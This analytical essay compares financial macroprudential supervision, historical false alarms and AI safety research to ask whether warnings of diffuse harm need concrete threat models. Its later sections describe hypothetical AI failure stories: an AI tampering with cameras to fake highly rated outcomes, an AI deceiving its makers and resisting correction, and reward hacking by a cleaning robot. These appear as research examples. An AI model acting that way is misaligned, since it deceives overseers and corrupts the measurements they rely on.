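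Whether the swap does more harm than good depends on how much worse it is to lose both banks than one. If only one fails, the other can take over its customers and continue lending. If a joint failure costs *J* times as much as a single failure, the average cost is 0.18 + 0.01*J* before the swap and 0.082*J* after it. The swap is harmful if *J* is greater than 2.5.

Nobody in this example has behaved badly, since spreading investments is standard advice. Someone who warned about the swap could not meet the demand for an actor, but with the records of both banks they could fully meet the demands for a pathway and a measurement. The supervisor misses the danger by looking at one bank at a time, so a more detailed threat model for either bank would not help.

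### Supervising each bank and supervising the system

Crockett (2000), in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, explained the difference between microprudential and macroprudential supervision to an audience of banking supervisors. He ran the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. Microprudential supervision tries to prevent individual institutions from failing, mainly to protect their depositors. Macroprudential supervision tries to limit the damage to the economy when large parts of the financial system get into trouble. Some engineers take a similar approach when they analyse the hazards of a whole system instead of each component.

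Crockett had two objections to the idea that the financial system is stable as long as every institution is sound. First, trying to prevent every bank failure is excessive, because the occasional failure of a single bank is not a serious problem and preventing them all weakens the incentive to be careful. Second, keeping each bank sound may not be enough to keep the system stable, because what is sensible for one bank can be dangerous when all banks do it. In a recession, for example, a bank protects itself by lending less, but if every bank does so, more borrowers go bankrupt and the banks' existing loans get worse.

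Crockett's colleague Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, distinguished two ways for a crisis to start. In one, a single institution fails and the losses spread to others that had dealings with it. His examples included Barings, a British bank that one trader ruined in 1995. He thought economists understood this process reasonably well. In the other, many institutions are exposed to the same risk, such as a fall in property prices, and suffer together. Borio argued that crises of this second kind, which have no single culprit, were much more costly and still poorly understood. His examples were the banking crises in Japan, East Asia and the Nordic countries.

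Both men described a similar pattern behind the large crises. In good years, asset prices and lending push each other up. Eventually something reverses the process, but nobody can predict what it will be or when. Borio called the triggering shock "the least interesting aspect of the story". On this view, the event demand is for the part of the warning that is hardest to supply and least useful.

Crockett observed that the usual indicators of risk are lowest near the peak of a boom, when, with hindsight, the danger is greatest. At that point, asset prices are high, few borrowers are defaulting and banks have set little aside for losses. A screener who demanded measurements and relied on these indicators would therefore be most confident in rejecting a warning shortly before the crisis.

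### Who warned before 2008

Borio and White presented *Whither monetary and financial stability?* (2004) at the central bankers' annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2003. They argued that low inflation could hide a dangerous growth in debt, and that central banks might sometimes need to raise interest rates during a boom even if consumer prices were stable. They described a mechanism and some warning signs, but did not name a bank or a date. Most central bankers at the time, including US Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan, doubted that they could reliably recognise a bubble and preferred to repair the damage after it burst.

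Two years later, at the same meeting, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, gave a more specific warning. He argued that fund managers and bankers earned large rewards in normal years for taking risks that would rarely go wrong but would be severe when they did, and that they had reasons to copy one another. After a shock, banks might not know which others had suffered losses, so they might stop lending to each other, which could lead to a full-blown crisis. This is a complete pathway to harm, and lending between banks did seize up in August 2007. Rajan did not say which loans would go bad or when.

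Rajan's audience was mostly unpersuaded. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise largely misguided. He compared modern finance to modern transport, where the worst accidents are bigger than before but people are much better off overall. Summers thought that restricting finance would sacrifice large gains to prevent a rare harm. He did not object that Rajan had failed to name a culprit or a date.

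In November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked economists in London why nobody had seen the crisis coming. The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a discussion and wrote to her in July 2009. According to its letter, many people had foreseen a crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and ferocity. One large bank reportedly had 4,000 risk managers. People had generally done their own jobs well by the usual standards, but had not seen how their actions combined, and no single authority was responsible for the result. The Academy described this as "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people".

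That explanation closely matches the two-bank example. But the letter also mentioned wishful thinking, the popularity of cheap credit and politicians' faith in markets, so it did not present the problem as purely intellectual.

### Was vagueness the reason for inaction?

The people who warned about the financial system admitted that they lacked detail. Borio wrote in 2003 that one could at best "sketch out broad directions for change", not identify concrete proposals. The BIS speech *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) criticised the available indicators for showing little about how different weaknesses might interact. A regulator who asked in 2004 how much extra capital a particular bank should hold would not have received a good answer.

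But more specific warnings failed too. Around 2000, Edward Gramlich, a governor of the Federal Reserve, privately proposed sending examiners into the mortgage companies that belonged to banking groups, because some of them were mistreating risky borrowers. He could name the lenders, the practice and the remedy, although he was mainly worried about the borrowers. Greenspan opposed the idea. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who led the American agency that oversees futures markets, had asked whether privately traded derivatives needed more regulation. (Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults.) Greenspan and the Treasury secretary publicly opposed her. That September, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions nearly collapsed, so she could also point to a specific event. Congress still exempted most of these contracts from regulation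 in 2000.

Spain acted on a vague warning. From 2000, it made its banks set money aside in good years for losses that nobody could yet link to a particular loan. According to *Building on the counter cyclical consensus*, a paper written during the crisis, support for such rules had previously come mainly from a few academics and international organisations, including the BIS. The Spanish reserves helped at first but were far too small to cover the losses when the property boom collapsed, and Spain needed European money to rescue its banks in 2012. Its regulators had been able to act without knowing who would cause a crisis or when, but they needed a better estimate of how large the losses could be.

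Knight, Crockett's successor at the BIS, thought that supervisors had made progress since 2000 but still faced analytical, institutional and political obstacles (*Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*, 2006). Only the analytical obstacles are about vagueness. Borio's account of incentives helps to explain the political ones. A bank manager who lends less in a boom is certain to lose customers now, and gains only if a slump comes later. A politician who restrains the boom faces a similar choice.

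Vagueness therefore probably made inaction easier to defend but was not its main cause. The evidence is limited, since people remember these warnings partly because they came true, and Gramlich's and Born's are only two cases. But if vagueness had been the main obstacle, Gramlich and Born would likely have had more success than Rajan did.

### The MetLife case

During the crisis, the US government had to rescue AIG, an insurer that the Federal Reserve did not supervise, after the company had sold banks protection against losses on their mortgage investments. Congress responded in 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which brings together the main financial regulators. The council can designate a financial company that isn't a bank for stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve if serious distress at the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability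 of the United States".

In December 2014 the council voted 9 to 1 to designate MetLife, a large life insurer, after receiving more than 21,000 pages of material from the company. MetLife sued, and Judge Collyer (2016) rescinded the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. The table summarises the three disputes that decided the case.

| Question | The council's position | MetLife's position | The judge's ruling |
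|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is distress at MetLife? | The law asks what would follow from distress, not whether it will occur | The council's guidance promised to assess the company's vulnerability | The council had dropped that promise without admitting it |
| How large would the losses be? | Total exposures show how closely a company is connected to others | The council should subtract collateral and likely repayments | The council never projected any losses |
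| What would designation cost? | The law does not require a cost-benefit analysis | Billions of dollars, which could weaken the company itself | The council had to consider the cost |

The council argued that estimating a probability would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" standard. A good reason for this view is that companies often look safest just before they fail. AIG had a double-A credit rating until the day before its rescue in September 2008, so a rule that designated only companies likely to fail would probably not have covered it.

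The dispute over losses comes closest to the question of diffuse harm. The council noted that investors held $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security and "could sustain losses" if the company got into trouble. It added that fairly small losses, spread across many institutions, could lead them all to sell assets in a way that destabilised markets. MetLife replied that $48.7 billion of its obligations were backed by collateral, which creditors could keep if it did not pay. The council answered that this moved the danger without removing it, because creditors would then sell the collateral, pushing down prices and hurting other owners of the same assets.

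That is a plausible pathway, and the swap between the two banks shows how protecting each party can fail to protect the system. But Collyer pointed out that the council had not estimated the effect on either route, including how large the losses would be, which institutions would have to sell, or how the market would become unstable. She wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". Investors could lose money in almost any large company, so accepting such exposure as proof would raise many false alarms.

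The council had declined to estimate either the probability of distress or the cost of a false alarm, and had only a rough upper limit on part of the loss from missing a real risk. Collyer was right that a regulator can't weigh a decision properly on that basis. But she objected because the council had departed from the standard it published in 2012 without giving a reason. She did not rule that every warning about the financial system needs a probability. She also noted that the council had chosen not to use the law's second test, under which a company's size or interconnectedness alone could justify designation.

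### The council's changing guidance

The government dropped its appeal in January 2018, after a change of administration. In 2019 the council adopted stricter guidance, which prioritizes risky activities over individual companies (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Before designating a company, the council must also compare costs with benefits and assess how likely the company is to get into distress.

The Biden administration reversed most of this in FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), which took effect in January 2024. The new guidance no longer required the council to try the activities-based approach first, do a cost-benefit analysis or assess the likelihood of distress. In March 2026 the council proposed changes that would largely restore the 2019 framework and make the path to designation longer and narrower, according to *Back to the Future* (2026), a summary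 by the law firm Debevoise. In July the council was still working on a final version, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). An account of the next meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes on the budget and minutes but none on the guidance.

These reversals roughly test whether a requirement's wording matters. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the council has not designated a company as systemically important in over a decade, a period that includes the looser 2023 guidance. Relaxing the demand for a probability was therefore not enough to produce a designation. The test is weak because an administration that opposed the looser guidance took office a year after it came into force.

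CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of government inspectors, found that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although it was supposed to meet every quarter. It did not meet because its work was organised around named companies and nobody had selected one for it to consider. The inspectors did not conclude that the council had neglected its duties, since two other committees met regularly to monitor risks. They suggested changing the rules so that the designations committee has to meet only when a company is under detailed review.

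Critics and supporters of the 2026 proposal disagree about whether it would leave risks unattended. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), written with two other campaign groups, objects that it would make dangerous companies harder to designate. ICI's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), from the trade association for investment funds, welcomes it and says the association has long favoured the activities-based approach. The association's members have an interest in avoiding designation, but the approach does have an advantage for diffuse risks. If a thousand funds all make the same risky investment, each may be too small to designate, but a rule for the activity would cover them all. However, the council can designate a company itself, but can only recommend that other regulators restrict an activity.

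### Tools that do not need a culprit

The idea of macroprudential supervision had existed for years, but warnings had not persuaded the leaders of the largest economies to endorse it. They did so only in 2009, after the crisis. But the tools that regulators then adopted don't require them to predict the next crisis or identify a company to blame for it.

In a stress test, regulators invent a bad event and calculate what it would do to each bank. In early 2009 the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banking groups against a deeper recession, with higher unemployment and a further fall in house prices. It estimated that they could lose about $600 billion over two years, and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. A stress test satisfies the event demand with a hypothetical event, which nobody has to believe will happen. Because every bank faces the same event, the test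 can also show that many would have losses at the same time.

The weak point of a stress test is the choice of event. Borio and Drehmann (2009), in *Towards an operational framework for financial stability*, warned that stress tests of the whole system could lull policymakers into a false sense of security. Predictability may add to the danger. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported in September 2026 that the Federal Reserve's board had voted 6 to 1 to seek comments on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years. Publishing the models lets outsiders find mistakes, but if banks learn which assets do well in the test, they may all buy them and become more alike, as the two banks that swapped assets did.

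Network models use data on what financial institutions owe one another. To see how a failure could spread, a researcher removes one bank from the model, writes off its debts, checks whether any of its lenders would fail, and repeats the process until no more do. But the two banks in the example owe each other nothing, so a map of debts would not connect them. A useful model also has to record which assets banks hold in common. Borio had argued that shared exposures mattered more than debts between banks in large crises, and cited a study of Austrian banks that supported this.

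Capital buffers require even less foresight, because the regulator does not need to know which asset will fall. Capital is the money a bank can lose before it fails. If the two banks that hold half of each asset could lose 65 instead of 50, they would fail only if one asset lost 120 and the other lost at least 60. The chance of a joint failure would drop from 8.2 percent to 0.64 percent.

Crockett had proposed building up such defences in good years and setting stricter standards for institutions whose failure would do more damage. International rules agreed after the crisis include both ideas. The largest banks must hold extra capital, and national regulators can require more from all banks when lending grows unusually fast, then lift the requirement in a downturn. The Federal Reserve explained in 2016 how it would set its version of this adjustable requirement, but kept it at zero through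 2025.

### What finance has that AI lacks

Financial supervisors have advantages that people who worry about diffuse AI harms mostly lack. Banks must report what they own and owe in money terms, so a supervisor can add the figures together. Crises are also frequent enough to study. Crockett cited estimates that more than a dozen banking crises in the previous 15 years had each cost over 10 percent of a country's annual output. Nobody has a similar record of institutions that lost the ability to check AI advice. A bank failure is also hard to miss, unlike an error that a hospital may repeat for years without noticing.

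The comparison is still closer in one respect than those with tobacco and climate change. Suppose every hospital replaces its diagnostic systems with the single most accurate AI model. Each hospital then makes fewer mistakes, so a test of any one hospital will show an improvement. But the hospitals now make the same mistakes at the same time, and doctors can no longer discover an error by noticing that another hospital reached a different diagnosis. A safety framework that tests one model at a time would miss this problem for the same reason that a microprudential supervisor would miss the two-bank problem.

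Much of the information needed to detect this already exists or would be cheap to collect. A health ministry could ask hospitals which models they use and run several models on the same old cases to see how often they get the same ones wrong. It would not need to wait for a disaster or decide who was responsible. Financial regulators have begun to consider some of AI's wider effects in this way. The council has a working group on AI, and at the council's July 2026 meeting, Treasury staff gave a briefing on how AI could affect labour and capital markets.

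A ministry could require hospitals to keep trained checkers, who would be the equivalent of a capital buffer. They would cost money every year and seem unnecessary in most years, but they could catch errors that nobody had predicted, just as banks hold capital against losses that no one has yet identified.

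## Warnings of diffuse harm that proved mistaken

Smoking, climate change and the 2008 financial crisis are famous partly because the people who warned about them were right. These cases show that a warning can be true when nobody can name a culprit or a date, but not how often such warnings are true. Suppose historians know of 20 vague warnings from one period that came true. We couldn't tell from those 20 histories whether people made 40 vague warnings in that period and were right half the time, or made 2,000 and were right 1 percent of the time.

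The first volume of the best-known collection of such histories, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, covered only missed risks, as Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume (2013). The editors of the first volume (2001) had invited industry representatives to send in examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked contributors when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do, which are questions suited to a hazard that turned out to be real.

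### The famines of the 1970s

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

Ehrlich warned of harm from a diffuse cause, billions of people having children. He could not name a culprit, but he met the other demands for a concrete threat model fairly well. He described how population would outgrow the food supply and lead to famine. He named the decade, and anyone could check the result by counting deaths. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* reports that he later complained that people quoted his "scenarios" as predictions. Ehrlich's book did call them possibilities, but in 1970 he told CBS News that "the end" would come within 15 years.

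Ehrlich forecast that famine would kill "hundreds of millions" of people in the 1970s. By a widely accepted count, it killed four to five million, most of them because of war. That is at most 2.5 percent of the forecast, even if "hundreds of millions" meant only 200 million. Over the next fifty years, the share of the world's people who were hungry fell from about one in four to about one in ten, while the population more than doubled. Ehrlich was right that the population would keep growing but wrong that food production could not keep up. *Population decline*, a 2024 review, attributes the difference largely to a technical revolution in agriculture. It is hard to argue that Ehrlich's warning prevented the disaster, because he had written that nothing could prevent it.

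Some experts doubted the pathway from the start. *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* recounts that the demographer Ansley Coale implicitly criticised the book in a 1968 address to fellow demographers. He argued that a population half the size of America's could still poison its air and water, so the number of people was a poor guide to the damage they would do. His objection concerned pollution rather than famine, but it shows that demanding a pathway can help by giving specialists a specific step to dispute.

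The fear of overpopulation did enormous harm. International organisations promoted and paid for programmes to reduce births in poor countries, and in many Indian states people had to accept sterilisation to obtain water, electricity or medical care. Smithsonian magazine reports that more than eight million people were sterilised in India in 1975 alone, and that China's one-child policy led to possibly 100 million coerced abortions. Ehrlich's book was only one cause, since others had raised the alarm before him and governments had their own reasons. Smithsonian magazine writes that he did not advocate the programmes' brutality, but Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objects that he wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments for a coercive campaign in India.

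### Cancer from power lines

In 1979, two researchers in Denver reported that children who lived near power lines were more likely to have leukaemia. They suspected the weak magnetic fields around the wires. Nearly everyone in a rich country lives with such fields, so even a small effect could have harmed many people.

The warning that power lines might cause leukaemia met a different set of demands. The electricity companies were easy to name, and researchers could measure the fields and count leukaemia cases, but there was no datable event or accepted causal pathway. The physicist Bennett, in *Cancer and power lines*, thought a link improbable because of how the fields compared with natural ones in the environment and the body. Others replied that cells might respond to a power line's signal because it is regular, unlike natural electrical noise. Nobody has confirmed such a mechanism, and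 the 2025 review *Causes of Childhood Cancer* still lists the mechanism as unidentified.

The statistical evidence linking magnetic fields to childhood leukemia weakened as more studies were published. According to *Risk Factors for Childhood Leukemia*, the combined relative risk from all published studies was about 2 in the mid-1990s and had dropped to 1.44 by 2017, although the decline was not statistically significant. *Pooled analysis of recent studies of magnetic fields and childhood leukemia* (2021) combined individual records from four recent studies, with 24,994 cases and 30,769 controls, and found an odds ratio of 1.01 for the most exposed children, or practically no extra risk.

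However, ARPANSA, Australia's radiation protection agency, describes another recent analysis that put the odds ratio at 1.37 above the same level of exposure, with a 95 percent range from 1.05 to 1.80. Few children live with fields that strong. If 1 percent of children did and the estimate of 1.37 were correct, the fields would account for about 4 in every 1,000 cases of childhood leukaemia. The evidence therefore rules out a major public health problem, but not a very small one.

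Fear of these fields cost Americans money long before they had this evidence. In *Responding to the potential health effects of electric and magnetic fields* (Resources for the Future, 1992), the risk researcher Keith Florig estimated that the response probably cost more than $1 billion a year, although no federal agency had limited exposure. Homes near power lines lost value, new lines were delayed, and manufacturers sold more expensive "low-field" screens and electric blankets. Some precautions also created dangers. For example, packing overhead wires closer together makes maintenance workers more likely to be electrocuted. *Shock Journalism* (Reason, 1995), an article hostile to the campaigners, cites Florig's testimony to Congress that burying the lines that worried them would cost about $200 billion.

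Florig did not think the spending was obviously foolish. If the fields were as dangerous as the early studies suggested, they would have caused between 100 and 1,000 cancer deaths a year in the United States, and he calculated that preventing those deaths could justify spending up to about $10 billion annually. Research cost about $20 million a year, a fiftieth of what people were already spending on precautions. A funder who pays to study a warning takes a much smaller risk than a government that rebuilds the electricity network because of it.

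### Specific and still wrong

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors published a paper in *Science* that gave an exact date for a population disaster. They fitted a formula to estimates of the world's population over two thousand years. The formula put the population at roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years remaining until late 2026, so it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, quotes their conclusion that our descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

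The formula implies more than 25 billion people by 2020, about three times the true number. The predicted date was also von Foerster's birthday, so he may not have been entirely serious. He and his colleagues predicted a definite event that could be clearly measured, but they had extended a curve without explaining why people would keep having children at the rate it required.

A more serious failure concerned a discrete harm. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and one theory of flu cycles predicted another epidemic in about 1977. Government scientists could therefore specify the virus, how it would spread and the season when it would return. President Ford decided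 to vaccinate the whole country.

The epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths by mid-December. The federal government spent more than $100 million on the programme and paid another $83 million to people who sued. Hansen and Tickner, who tell this story in detail, think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. But two studies, one on human volunteers and one on monkeys, had already suggested that the virus was mild, and officials gave dissenting views too little attention.

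| Warning | Actor | Pathway | Event | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass famine (1968) | Not met | Met, with one false step | Largely met: the 1970s | Met: famine deaths |
| Infinite population (1960) | Not met | Barely met: a curve | Met: a single day | Met: population |
| Power lines (1979) | Met: electricity companies | Not met | Not met | Met: fields and cancer cases |
| Swine flu (1976) | Met: a known virus | Met | Met: the next flu season | Met: infections |

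The swine flu warning met every demand for a concrete threat model but was wrong. Early warnings about smoking were right even though they lacked a detailed mechanism. Specificity is therefore not a reliable sign that a warning is true. True warnings might still be specific more often than false ones, but four cases are too few to show whether they are.

All four warnings met the demand for measurement, which may be another selection effect, since people could discover that the warnings were wrong only because there was something to count. If someone had warned in 1968 that television would slowly make people worse at reasoning, without proposing a way to measure the effect, nobody could have added the warning to the table even if it was false. A list of known failures will therefore contain too few vague warnings, just as a list of known successes leaves out the mistakes.

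### Hansen's count of false alarms

Several researchers have tried to count mistaken warnings instead of citing examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for cases in which regulators had acted against a risk that did not exist. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", checked websites and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of works by critics of regulation. One of these works was *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, published by the American advocacy group ACSH.

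They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had taken mandatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk was absent. Hansen and Tickner's 2013 chapter, a later version of the review, lists a verdict on every case.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
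| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

Besides swine flu, the false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, which was given a warning label; irradiated food, which American regulators were reluctant to allow; and a crop disease, which prompted a 1971 decision to plant extra maize. Saccharin and irradiated food were suspected of having small effects on many people, while an epidemic and a failed harvest are closer to discrete events. This even split gives no sign that warnings of diffuse harm fail more often, but four cases are far too few to tell.

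Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. Of the 88 cases critics complained about, 4 met a strict definition of a false alarm. That is less than 5 percent, but it doesn't measure the share of warnings that were wrong. If all the undecided and unregulated cases turned out to be false alarms too, the number would rise from 4 to 47, or 53 percent. This is an upper limit, since some of those risks may be real, but it shows that the result depends heavily on how the cases are classified.

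The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. Scientists can rarely be confident that something is harmless, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer. Hansen and Tickner class electromagnetic fields as undecided. That is fair, but it means that a costly fear with little evidence behind it doesn't count against precaution. Their rule about regulation excludes the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, even though large studies found no link and vaccination rates in Britain fell.

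Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the original review also labelled many uncertain risks as real. In his examples, the review treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as known causes. He argued that a reviewer using such criteria could class even non-existent risks as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that their judgements are partly subjective and published the full list so that others could repeat the exercise.

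A more basic limit is that a review of regulated hazards is weak evidence about warnings that never reached a regulator. Agencies usually demand a good deal of evidence, and courts and affected companies can challenge them if they act without it. Most weak warnings fail before this stage. A low number of false alarms among regulations may therefore show only that regulators are strict. An AI safety team can't use that number to estimate what share of the unfiltered warnings it receives are true.

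### What a fair sample would need

To estimate that share, researchers would have to collect warnings before anyone knew the outcome. They would record how well each warning met each of the four demands, then check years later whether the harm had occurred.

In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur examined 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, drawn from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977. Lawless compiled the list before scientists had settled many of the disputes, so he could not have chosen only the warnings that proved right. Mazur judged the cases about a generation later and found 18 valid warnings and 13 mistaken ones, according to a review of the book by Resources for the Future.

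That is 58 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent range runs from about 41 to 74 percent. The sample includes only warnings that became public controversies. The verdicts also depend on who judges the warnings. Hansen and Tickner classed two alleged false alarms from Mazur's book, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, as real risks.

Mazur also looked for early features that separated the true warnings from the false ones. Warnings were more often true if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if they came from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often true if the news was not already full of other health threats. The amount of publicity made no difference. Mazur does not appear to have tested whether warnings that named a cause, a pathway or a date were more often true.

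Researchers could add that test without waiting decades by drawing warnings at random from newspapers, scientific journals and official reports of the 1950s to 1980s, including warnings that nobody acted on. One group would read only the original texts and score them against the four demands. A second group, who had not seen the scores, would judge whether each warning proved true. If half of the specific warnings and 30 percent of the vague ones proved true, the researchers would need about 186 warnings, 93 of each kind, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is six times as many cases as Mazur had.

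The judges would also have to assess warnings that people heeded. If a government bans a chemical and the predicted cancers never appear, the warning may have been false or the ban may have worked. The judges could sometimes tell by looking at countries that did not act, but they would have to exclude cases where every country did. Even fifty years might not be long enough to judge the slowest harms, and the study would have to report how many warnings remained unresolved instead of counting them as false.

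## Whether research can do without concreteness

A regulator can make banks hold capital against losses that nobody has identified, but a researcher can't study a danger without choosing something to build, measure or prove. Many AI safety researchers therefore see concreteness as a condition of doing any work. If they are right, the requirement may be worth keeping even though it excludes some real risks and, as the swine flu case showed, admits some false ones.

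### What a failure story is for

Paul Christiano gave this defence its strongest form in 2021, when he described his own research method. He works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, and he was looking for a way to train AI that would never produce a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between thinking of a training method that might be safe and trying to tell a plausible story about how it fails. If he can tell such a story, he revises the method or looks for a new one.

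One of Christiano's examples is an AI that predicts what a set of cameras would show after each possible plan. It learns how people rate such videos, then looks for the plan they would rate highest. In his story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do, so some plans gain influence in ways no person could notice. The AI uses that influence to tamper with the cameras, and the fake scenes look better than any real future could. Christiano did not know whether or when this would happen, but the story was consistent with everything he knew about the world, which was enough for him to keep looking for a better method.

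Because such a story has steps, people can check them. In another of Christiano's stories, an AI predicts events by simulating the world atom by atom. He found that this was impossible, because a computer can't run that detailed a simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He revised the story so that the AI used a coarser simulation, and the problem it described remained. People can't correct a general worry this way. Another researcher suggested that one could object to any training method because nobody fully controls the patterns of thought an AI learns. That objection can't help anyone choose between methods, since it applies equally to all of them. Christiano replied that it wasn't a story in his sense, because a story has to describe how something bad happens.

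Christiano asks only for a pathway, so his stories need no malicious person, date or probability. He also treats one plausible story as enough to reject a method. That makes sense for him because a theorist loses a few days and one idea to a false alarm, while a missed risk could mean an AI that deceives its makers. A company that had to withdraw a product whenever somebody told a plausible story would lose far more from each false alarm, so it couldn't simply adopt his standard.

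A pathway also helps a funder compare risks. Suppose AI-assisted weapons have an expected toll of 20,000 deaths, and a $10 million project would reduce that by 1 percent, saving 200 lives on average. Reliance on AI advice might have an expected toll of 200,000 deaths, but if nobody can say how the harm comes about, the same money might reduce it by anything from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, saving between 20 and 2,000 lives. The funder can't tell which project to choose, even though the second risk is ten times larger. Knowing that the harm depends on hospitals losing their trained checkers would narrow the range in a way that knowing whom to blame would not, because the funder could then estimate what it costs to keep the checkers.

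Without some limit, a list of worries can also grow indefinitely. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point to a public catalogue of AI risks at MIT whose many entries often overlap, and they write that current methods can't handle so many variables and their interactions. Rescorla warned internet engineers of the same problem in 2001.

Asked online why so few people had written detailed accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe, Christiano guessed that one reason was that "anything concrete is almost certainly wrong". He said that a detailed story takes a long time to write, that it's unclear what anyone will do with it, and that some reader with the right background will spot an obvious mistake. He thought this was demoralising, especially if people then used the mistake to dismiss the author's whole view. He added that a threat model is somewhat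 broader than a concrete story, and that he was less sure how much work people had done on threat models.

These drawbacks probably affect people who study diffuse harms more. Writing a story about twenty years of change in hospitals, ministries and labour markets requires some knowledge of all three, and more specialists can find errors in it. Those errors may be real without refuting the main claim, as with Christiano's mistake about simulation.

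### Five problems and what they left out

Concreteness has shaped AI safety research before. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues, argued that people could discuss AI accidents productively without invoking superintelligent machines, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. It proposed five problems instead, illustrated with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a harmful side effect), or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it because its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking). The other three problems were supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort, letting it explore safely, and making it cope with conditions unlike those of its training.

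Researchers could start on these problems immediately. In 2017 a team at DeepMind published a set of small grid-shaped test environments for several of them. A program pursues a stated goal in these environments while a hidden measure records whether it behaves safely. This let a student with a laptop test the concern that AI might pursue its goals too literally.

But Amodei and colleagues had limited their discussion to the machine itself, mentioning fairness, privacy and economic effects as separate subjects. Raji and Dobbe replied in 2020 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which examined real failures of deployed systems. They found that the existing vocabulary described a range of these failures, but that understanding them more fully required a wider framing that included the people and institutions around the technology.

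The narrower framing misses part of the hospital example. A researcher who studies how models behave in unfamiliar conditions might find that a model gives bad advice about a new disease, but would have no reason to notice that the last doctor able to spot the bad advice had retired. Raji and Dobbe are therefore arguing about where to draw the boundary, and someone who agrees with them can still ask for just as much detail.

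### A test case: gradual disempowerment

An argument about a much more diffuse harm has since been examined this way in public. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seeking power. On this view, economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well because they couldn't work without people, and that reason disappears once AI does most jobs better. According to a summary for lay readers, a state that taxes AI profits instead of its citizens' labour has little incentive to represent them. Companies that replace people with AI can use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Anyone who resists these pressures eventually loses out to competitors who go along with them.

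The argument describes a pathway to harm but includes no culprit, date or agreed way to measure the harm, so it's a good test of what happens to a diffuse harm when experienced researchers press for detail.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that giving everyone an AI system that faithfully represented their interests would address the problem fairly directly. He also tried to find out exactly where he disagreed with the paper. The disagreement might be over whether everyone would get such a system, or over whether people would lose control even if everyone did. He guessed the second, and a co-author confirmed this, saying that even perfectly loyal AI representatives would not necessarily be enough.

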